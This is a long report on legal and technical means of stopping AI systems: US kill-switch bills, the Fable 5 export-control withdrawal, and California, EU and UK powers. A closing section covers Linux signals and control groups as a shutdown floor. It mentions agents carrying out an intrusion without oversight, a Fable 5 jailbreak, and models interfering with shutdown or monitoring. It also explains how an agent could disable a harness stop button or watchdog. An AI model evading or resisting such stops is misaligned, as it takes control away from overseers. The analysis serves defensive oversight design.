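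The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating data), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

This duty to verify is one of the best parts of the bill, because a company can confirm a stop in good faith and be wrong, as OpenAI's incomplete shutdown in July showed. Outside inspectors would have some chance of noticing the mistake. But the bill sets no deadline for the audit, and the duty to audit begins only when the company confirms the stop. If a company delayed its confirmation, the Secretary would have to rely on the bill's general powers to investigate and issue subpoenas.

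A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also seek review in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order.

The bill does not say when an order expires or what a company must do to have it lifted. A company that fixed the fault on the tenth day would have missed the 48-hour window. It could go to court or informally ask the Secretary to withdraw the order, but the bill gives it no right to a new decision based on the repair.

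#### Penalties and status

After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue test, the higher fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the technology. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the technology would take in more than $20 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for further relief.

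A separate clause could weaken the penalties considerably. The bill does not count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a faulty report, but the clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. A company whose stop mechanism failed because of a software bug could therefore claim 30 days to repair it.

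In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants the House to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. If Congress does not pass it by then, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will then be in the majority party's leadership.

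### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, is a much broader bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Most of it concerns safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and the relationship between federal and state law. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. This power would therefore cover training and unreleased models, which the AI Kill Switch Act either does not clearly cover or does not cover at all.

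A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Other parts of the bill apply only to companies above certain levels of revenue and spending, but emergency orders could apply to any developer of a frontier model. The Secretary could also issue a narrow order that restricts particular users, uses or means of access, or forbids a use only while a specified safeguard is missing.

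#### The threshold of catastrophe

The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving assistance that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
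- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes information that is available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

Section 8 doesn't require that anything has gone wrong yet, so the Secretary could act on the biological-weapon evaluation that would leave the Secretary of Homeland Security without grounds. But it requires a much larger scale of harm than the AI Kill Switch Act. The Hugging Face agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it would have been hard to show that their intrusion threatened 50 people or $1 billion of property. If a model unexpectedly killed 20 people, an order would be possible under the AI Kill Switch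 Act, while under section 8 the Secretary would need evidence that something worse might follow.

The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers a present risk of a catastrophe that is years away. A court might well insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but a Secretary who wanted to act early could argue for the literal reading.

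#### Provisional and final orders

The process would begin with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary determination, before making a formal finding or completing a technical assessment. The company would first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary determined in writing that there was no time. The order would take effect when the Secretary served it on the company.

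The company would have 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from receiving the application to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, though a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary could preside. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever came first.

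To extend the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order while the provisional order was in force. If the company applied on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days of the provisional order would remain. If the Secretary did not decide the application within the 45 days, the provisional order would end, and the Secretary could not issue another on materially the same facts. Government delay would therefore release the company under the FRONTIER Act but leave it bound under the AI Kill Switch Act, the other House bill.

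A final order would require a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. The order would last 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days would need a new finding based on current facts. Every emergency order would have to include a timeline for compliance and the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the company met those criteria or the imminent risk had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a company's application. The AI Kill Switch Act has no comparable rules on restarting.

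Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a company might lose 45 days of business without ordinary judicial review. The federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard that generally favours the government. Filing suit would not suspend the order.

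#### Who and what an order would bind

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It would also bind anyone else who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them in the restricted activity. That could plausibly include a cloud company that knowingly kept running a suspended model for its developer. Section 8 might therefore cover an intervention owner that the AI Kill Switch Act would not.

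Unless the Secretary specified otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned or compressed copies, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. An order naming OpenAI's main model would therefore have required the company to find and stop these derivatives too.

Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Attorney General could obtain a court injunction without proving irreparable harm, which courts usually require. Anyone who wilfully violated an order, or wilfully directed someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Prison may deter executives more than a fine their company can afford.

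The Secretary would receive some information from independent verification organisations, licensed private assessors that the largest developers would have to retain. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. That is faster than the 15 days in the other bill, but slow for an intrusion in progress.

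Trahan published a revised summary on November 19. The bill it describes would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal rules do, whereas the July text would bar states from adding obligations in several areas. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed, so the July version remains the only bill text for section 8.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

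On September 16, 2026, Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block. He said that under the bill, any advanced AI model sold in the United States "has got to have a kill switch", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Developers, not the federal government, would be responsible for using the switch.

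Press accounts differ on which models the bill would cover. The Express Tribune refers to advanced AI systems, while Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026) describes a duty for superintelligent models. Depending on which description is right, the bill could cover many products already on sale or none of them.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the bill was too broad. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligent AI first. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could cause more delay. The next day, Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI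 ‘kill switch’* (2026).

Paul's objection has some force against a mandate without clear limits, but less against the House bills, because their thresholds would exclude a doctor and most makers of medical software. A prescription tool built on a covered model would still stop working if the model's provider had to shut it down, so the tool's users would need a fallback.

One senator's objection is little evidence of how the Senate would have voted. But Kennedy himself saw "no appetite" among Republican senators for acting on AI. Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to legislate before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

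### Why a stop needs both capability and authority

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Emergency Button Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep a stop capability | Yes, four named capabilities | No express duty | Yes, by Kennedy's account |
| Power to order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | None; companies decide |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | The company's own judgment |
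| Verification | Government audit after the company confirms | No audit specific to orders | None in Kennedy's reported remarks |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating the emergency provisions | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | None in Kennedy's reported remarks |
| Latest status | In House committee, late November 2026 | Revised summary on November 19, 2026, without new text | Blocked in the Senate, September 16, 2026 |

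A law like Kennedy's would require a company to keep a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. It would not have helped after the June 27 alert, when OpenAI's staff decided against a stop. It could still have helped in July, when OpenAI wanted to stop its models and took days to find them all.

The July shutdown also illustrates the weakness of a bill that only authorizes shutdown orders. OpenAI already had strong reasons to finish quickly, and a government deadline would not have supplied the tools it lacked or a complete list of checkpoints. The prospect of fines might persuade companies to prepare in advance, but orders would probably be rare, and a company may prefer a small chance of a large fine to the certain cost of building and maintaining a stop capability.

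The Commerce Department might be able to fill this gap in the FRONTIER Act by regulation. The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents. The department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and could try to include a working stop capability. Whether it did so would depend on the officials in charge, and the requirement would not cover smaller developers that would be subject to emergency orders but not required to write a framework.

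Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act also see a commercial case for being able to shut AI systems down. In a news release from the Office of Rep. Lieu, Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argued that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who cannot. MuleSoft already sells an agent kill switch, so some demand exists. But customers pay for a way to stop their own agents, and may care much less whether the provider can stop a model everywhere.

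Congress could combine the capability duty and audit in the AI Kill Switch Act with the time limits and restart rules in section 8, but it could not rely on the two bills working together as written. Section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act does not. The Secretary of Homeland Security could argue that an order responded to a past incident and so rested on a different ground. But an incident serious enough to justify shutting down a whole model would often also be evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the company could argue in court that the order was unenforceable.

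## Other legal powers to stop an AI system, and who should hold them

On June 12, 2026, six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest and most powerful models. No law gave officials a specific power to shut down AI systems. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. Anthropic cut off customers worldwide that evening.

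### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public days earlier. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes it as essentially Mythos, a restricted-access model, with safeguards added for public use. The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around those safeguards.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models such as OpenAI's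 GPT-5.5 could also find.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no specifics about the security concern. US citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it removed the models for everyone.

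HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. If that period began when the letter arrived, it ended at 6:51 pm. Willison (2026) still had access at 9:01 pm, as recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A script that sent Fable 5 a request about once a minute got its last answer just before 9:58 and an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. We can't tell from one user's log when the last customer lost access, and Anthropic may have spent much of the delay on legal advice rather than engineering. The log is still a rare independent measurement of how long a large developer takes to withdraw a commercial model.

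Users got an error message that Fable 5 was unavailable, with a recommendation to use another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. They would see the same message whether Anthropic had ended the model's processes or only stopped sending them requests. The difference hardly matters for an order about access, but it would matter a great deal if the danger came from an agent running inside Anthropic.

#### Whether access is an export

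Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Commerce had used an "is informed" notice, a confidential letter in which its Bureau of Industry and Security tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The notice takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

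Neither provision establishes that letting someone use a model is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 receives the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

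Commerce's best reply is that access to a model's answers might amount to a release of the technology if those answers can transfer the model's abilities. The transfer would happen through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a large number of another model's answers. The Harvard essay finds this reply unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

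Rozenshtein finds the government's argument somewhat stronger. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might qualify. But to justify banning all foreign access on that basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block such answers, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because members doubted existing law covered it.

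#### How the order ended

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on June 23. Three days later, Anthropic enabled Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on July 1. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime.

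The withdrawal shows that a government can get a hosted model taken offline within an evening if the developer obeys. It is much weaker evidence that a government could stop a system that has escaped its developer's control, because Anthropic held the weights, ran the service and knew where to cut it off. The order came ten days after President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary review process for new models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes the order as contrary to the administration's stated approach.

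### California's route to a shutdown power

In 2024, California came close to requiring developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* was motivated by concern that AI without proper human control could help people create weapons of mass destruction. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. The developer would not have had to stop copies controlled by others.

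The bill also extended the duty to companies that rent out large computing clusters. They would have had to be able to cut off the resources a customer was using to train or run models, so a second party could also have stopped a system. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto letter, he agreed that developers should have safety protocols, but objected that the bill might restrict large companies "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, as quoted in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

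The law he signed a year later, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), kept the written safety frameworks and incident reports but dropped the shutdown duty and the outside audits. Its definition of catastrophic risk is similar to the one in the federal FRONTIER Act. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An incident is reportable as a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face breach probably fell outside that category.

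After the breach, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed, and on September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists one possible change as a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation that would keep checking that it works. SB 1047 required a shutdown capability to exist before training began, but a developer's hosts and software change every week, so repeated checks are an improvement. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of four outside experts who advised the agencies, counted whether a model "can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field.

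The agencies' recommendations, published on November 18, would require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Another proposal would let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, which is closer to a pause on development than to an emergency stop.

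Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, and that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". They will have to decide which official can order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long. They will also have to consider that a state order could cut off users around the world, as the Commerce letter did, because several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. Congress might overrule the state first, since the July text of the FRONTIER Act would limit state rules on AI safety.

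### European and British powers

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, and it also provides a power to remove models from the market. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must design it so that the people overseeing it can use a "stop" button or similar procedure to bring it to rest in a safe state. The rules for industrial machinery impose a similar requirement.

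The people who can stop a system under Article 14 of the EU AI Act usually work for the organisation that uses it. An employer could therefore halt its own screening tool while the underlying model continued to serve everyone else. Article 14 does not give regulators the power to stop a system. The Act originally applied this rule to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

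Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, is the nearest European equivalent to a government stop order. Under it, the Commission can request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A provider that fails to comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

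The Commission has a much clearer legal basis for restricting a model than Commerce had in June. But it may act more slowly, because Article 93 has no emergency timetable and lets officials open a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. Its power also covers only the EU market, so a model that could be used to attack computers anywhere would remain available to attackers outside Europe.

In Britain, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have let ministers shut down AI systems or data centres, but the government rejected it. Including data centres would have let ministers act when a developer could not or would not. But shutting down a data centre could also have disrupted many customers who had nothing to do with the emergency.

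### Developer, minister, court or independent body

Klaassen and Frazier warned in October that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Half of US adults think AI development should be paused, which may tempt lawmakers to create the power before settling these questions.

#### The case for public authority

A developer knows its own system best and can act fastest. But it bears most of the losses from a stop and may suffer only a small part of the harm if the system keeps running. Hugging Face had no say when OpenAI's staff let their evaluation continue after the June 27 alert. Newsom accused Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and so "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". This conflict of interest exists even in a well-meaning company, and is the best reason to give someone outside the company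 the power to order a stop.

Some of the companies accept that the government should be able to block a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote shortly before the Commerce letter arrived that it should have this power if third-party assessment found the model's risks unacceptable. Anthropic repeated the point while protesting against the order, and asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* treats it as settled that the government, not the companies, will decide when a model is too dangerous. Companies and officials now disagree mainly about the procedure.

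Supporters of executive power can also argue that it is fast. If the Fable 5 jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, attackers could have used it throughout a month of hearings. But the government can act quickly only if it learns of a danger early. It learned of the jailbreak from a private company. In July, even OpenAI learned of its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion too late for a minister with unlimited powers to have ordered a stop. A public stop power is probably most useful when a company declines to deal with a known danger, and California's recommendations would limit the power to roughly those cases.

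#### Abuse and vague triggers

The June order is also the best evidence that these powers could be abused. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar ones on other models with comparable hacking abilities, according to Rozenshtein. CEPA, a think tank, notes that the US government had reviewed Fable 5 before its release and then disabled it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint.

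This does not prove retaliation. Officials may have sincerely believed the warning, and they withdrew the order after 18 days. But the letter explained so little that neither Anthropic nor the public could judge whether the order was retaliatory. The problem is not limited to one administration. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in the same week that its agencies recommended a power to shut down models like OpenAI's. A future governor might find it hard to keep the use of that power separate from the lawsuit, or to convince OpenAI that it was separate.

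Written reasons, expiry dates and court review would make abuse harder, and the FRONTIER Act includes versions of each. They would not prevent it entirely, because an official with a political motive can write a plausible finding, judges often defer to the executive on national security, and customers may leave before a court rules.

Vague triggers make the problem worse. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak justifies a withdrawal, officials can withdraw almost any model they choose. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government has a kill switch "every time a vulnerability surfaces".

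A better test would be how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, as Anthropic said, withdrawing Fable 5 alone gave the public very little protection. Nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI system might go wrong, which is the case for a broad trigger. But when the evidence is weak, this supports a short or narrow restriction much better than a worldwide shutdown.

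Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) raises a different objection in its headline, that the switch itself is dangerous. A central mechanism for stopping a model would attract attackers, who could use it to take down services that hospitals or utilities rely on. But Anthropic was already able to withdraw its models worldwide in June, without any law requiring a kill switch. For hosted models, the sensible response is therefore to protect the mechanism, for instance by requiring two people to approve a fleet-wide stop.

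#### Foreign users' trust

A US stop order can cut off people who have no vote in the United States and little chance of a remedy there. The June order went further and cut people off because they were foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. The order also threatened Anthropic's own work because it barred foreign employees who might have helped fix the flaw.

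Foreign customers could respond by switching to models whose weights they can download and run themselves. Nobody can withdraw such a model remotely, so careless use of a stop power could increase the share of the world's AI that no one can stop. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot halt the spread of frontier AI and that the United States would do better to regulate AI at home.

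The reply is that foreign users also need protection from a dangerous model, and that any government with authority over a developer can already put pressure on it. A predictable legal process might reassure foreign users more than having none. An order would be more reassuring if it treated all users alike and if US officials shared their evidence with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release and could have given a second opinion on the jailbreak.

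#### Courts and independent bodies

Courts are better suited to deciding whether a stop should continue than to starting one. They are more independent than ministers, but they can act only when somebody brings a case. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but usually relies on the parties' own evidence about a system the judge cannot examine. Legion Legaltech's lawsuit was only a week old when Commerce lifted the controls.

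An independent technical body could assess models' security risks. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government used blunt tools in June because it had no trusted, standardised way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies. Much of the disagreement over Fable 5 was factual. A neutral tester could have tried the jailbreak on Fable 5, given GPT-5.5 the same task and reported within a day or two whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything new.

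It is hard to keep testers independent if developers choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. California's recommendations suggest the state could assign evaluations itself. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed California ballot measure would go further by creating a commission that could certify evaluators and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. Regulated companies would help fund it through fees. Such a commission would be further from daily politics than a minister, but whoever appointed its members would still influence it.

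Different stages of an emergency call for different decision-makers. The developer has to be responsible for the first minutes, because nobody else can see what is happening. If the developer refused to stop the system, a minister or commission could impose a stop of perhaps a few days, but would have to give the evidence to an independent tester at once. Extending the stop would require both the tester's findings and a judge's approval. Under these rules, Commerce could still have acted on the evening of June 12, but it would have had to prove its case within days to keep Fable 5 offline until the end of the month.

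## Controls on the host machine

A stop order from a minister or an engineer takes effect only when a computer stops running a program. Up to four layers on a single host can stop a program. The application, here the model server or the agent harness, is the top layer. The kernel, the next layer down, is the core of the operating system; it starts programs and controls their access to memory, files and the network. If the host is a virtual machine, a hypervisor runs beneath the kernel. The baseboard management controller is the bottom layer. DMTF, the industry association behind the Redfish standard for managing servers remotely, describes this controller as typically an independent microprocessor with its own firmware.

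| Layer | What it can stop | Typical speed | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | A request, a session or a task | By the agent's next step, if the harness is responding | The harness's code, and perhaps the model |
| Kernel | A process, a group of processes or a type of operation | Usually under a second | The kernel and every account with administrator rights |
| Hypervisor | A virtual machine | Almost at once to pause or end it; up to minutes to save its memory | The hypervisor, the system it runs on and its administrators |
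| Management controller | The whole physical machine | Seconds | The controller's firmware, network and passwords |

Each layer can stop the layers above it but has little protection against the layers below. An agent that takes over the kernel of a virtual machine can switch off every control that kernel enforces, yet it normally cannot prevent the hypervisor from pausing the machine. Whoever carries out a stop should therefore use a layer below any the agent might control.

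Some host-level controls are standing limits, such as a memory cap, which apply from the moment a program starts. Others are stops, such as ending a process, which take effect only when somebody gives an order. A runtime floor needs both. Standing limits work when nobody is watching, but only against dangers that somebody foresaw. A stop can also handle unforeseen dangers, though it is delayed until the danger has been detected and someone has decided to act.

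### Why the application cannot be its own floor

Many harnesses have a stop button. Between steps, the harness checks whether an operator has pressed it and, if so, shuts down cleanly. This is often the best way to make a controlled stop, because the harness tracks which work is half done. But the harness may never reach the check if its main loop has a fault or it is waiting for a command that never returns.

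The agent's account is a more serious weakness. On Linux, a program normally has all the permissions of the account it runs under. If an agent can run commands under the same account as its harness, it can edit the harness's files or start a second copy of the harness without the button. Moving the button into a separate watchdog program does not help if the watchdog also runs under that account, since the agent could end it. Administrator rights worsen the problem because they can override almost every restriction the kernel enforces, and developers often give coding agents these rights so the agents can install software.

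AI models have interfered with shutdown or monitoring mechanisms, both in tests and in their developers' own systems. A control that the agent could undo with a command may still be useful, but it does not count as part of the minimum set.

TechTarget, a trade publication, likewise advises companies to keep an agent's kill switch outside the harness and the model's reasoning loop. It argues that an agent that can ignore a stop command will do so. That claim is too strong, since agents routinely stop when told to. The advice is still sound, because a program that has hung is as unresponsive to a stop command as a hostile one.

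### Ending one process

The most basic stop on a Linux host is a signal, a short message that the kernel delivers to a process. The SIGTERM signal is a request to end, so a program can save its work first or keep running. SIGKILL forces the program to end. According to Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*, a process cannot catch, block or ignore it.

To use SIGKILL, an administrator looks up the process's identification number and sends the signal to that number. The kernel then ends the process without running any more of its code, frees its memory and closes its network connections. Files stay as they were after the last write, which may leave a change unfinished. A common procedure, which amounts to a category 1 stop, is to send SIGTERM, wait perhaps ten seconds and then send SIGKILL to any process still running.

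SIGKILL usually ends a process very quickly, but a process waiting inside the kernel for a faulty disk or device may not exit until the wait ends. An operator therefore needs to check that the process has exited.

SIGKILL ends only the processes an operator names, which is its main weakness. A coding agent may have started a test suite, a local web server and several scripts, and these normally keep running after the harness dies. An operator who tries to end them one at a time may fall behind, because a program can start new processes faster than a person can list them.

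Linux can also pause a process with the signal SIGSTOP. Linux man-pages lists SIGSTOP alongside SIGKILL as impossible to catch, block or ignore. The paused process keeps its memory and continues when it receives SIGCONT. It can't send that signal itself while paused, but any other program under the same account normally can, so one of the agent's own scripts could resume the harness. SIGSTOP therefore fails the test for a floor.

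### Freezing or killing a group

Linux handles leftover programs with control groups (cgroups). According to *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference document for the current version, every process belongs to exactly one group, and each new process starts in its parent's group. Groups form a tree, and an administrator controls each one by writing to files that the kernel provides for it.

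Stopping an agent this way takes some preparation:

1. Before the agent starts, the administrator creates a group and launches the harness inside it. Moving the harness in later would leave behind any programs it had already started.
2. To suspend the agent, the administrator writes "1" to the file `cgroup.freeze`. Every process in the group and its subgroups stops running. This can take some time, and the kernel reports "frozen 1" in another file, `cgroup.events`, when it is complete.
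3. To end the agent, the administrator writes "1" to `cgroup.kill`. The kernel sends SIGKILL to the whole tree, including any process that starts while the operation is under way.
4. To confirm the result, the administrator reads the "populated" value in `cgroup.events`. Zero means that no live process remains in the group or below it.

A frozen group keeps its memory, open files and credentials, so an investigator can examine the agent before releasing or killing it. The kernel adds up how long each group has been frozen, which gives a partial record of when the agent was unable to act. If the group contains a model server, work already sent to a GPU may finish, but the frozen process cannot send any more. The weights stay in GPU memory, so the server can restart quickly. Killing the group leaves only what its processes had already written to disk or sent elsewhere.

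Groups also pass the test for a floor, as long as the agent is not an administrator. An administrator can let an ordinary account organise its own subgroups, which is called delegation. That account can move processes within its part of the tree but not out of it. If the administrator freezes the parent group, everything below it stays frozen whatever the subgroups' settings. Heo states that nothing in a delegated part of the tree can escape the resource limits set above it.

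However, most hosts run background services that start programs on request, such as schedulers and container managers. If an agent asks one of them to run a script, the new process belongs to the service's group instead of the agent's. Killing the agent's group leaves that script running, even though the "populated" value falls to zero. The administrator can avoid this by denying the agent access to such services or by stopping the whole virtual machine.

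#### Limits on processor time and memory

Groups can also have standing limits. The file `cpu.max` specifies how much processor time a group may use and the period over which the kernel counts it, both in microseconds. The entry "200000 100000" allows 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000, equivalent to two processors running constantly. On a host with 16 processors, that is 12.5% of the total. Other files limit memory and the number of processes, although Heo describes the tracking of memory as "not completely water-tight". The kernel applies none of these limits until an administrator sets them.

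A processor limit does little to restrain an agent whose model runs elsewhere. Suppose that each step the agent takes requires 20 seconds of waiting for the model and 0.1 seconds of processor time on the host. If the administrator limits the group to a tenth of one processor, the 0.1 seconds becomes about one second, and the whole step takes about 21 seconds instead of 20.1, an increase of less than 5%. A large compilation on the same host would take at least ten times as long. The limit therefore protects other users of the machine from programs that use too much processor time, but it barely slows an agent that can do harm with a few short commands.

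The limit is no better suited to a model server, because it counts time on the host's CPUs, while most inference work happens on GPUs. It also does not apply to processes with real-time priority, although an ordinary account normally needs permission to claim that priority.

### Limiting what a program may do

A running program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file or contact another computer. An administrator can therefore restrict an agent by configuring the kernel to refuse some of these requests while the agent keeps running.

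#### System-call filters

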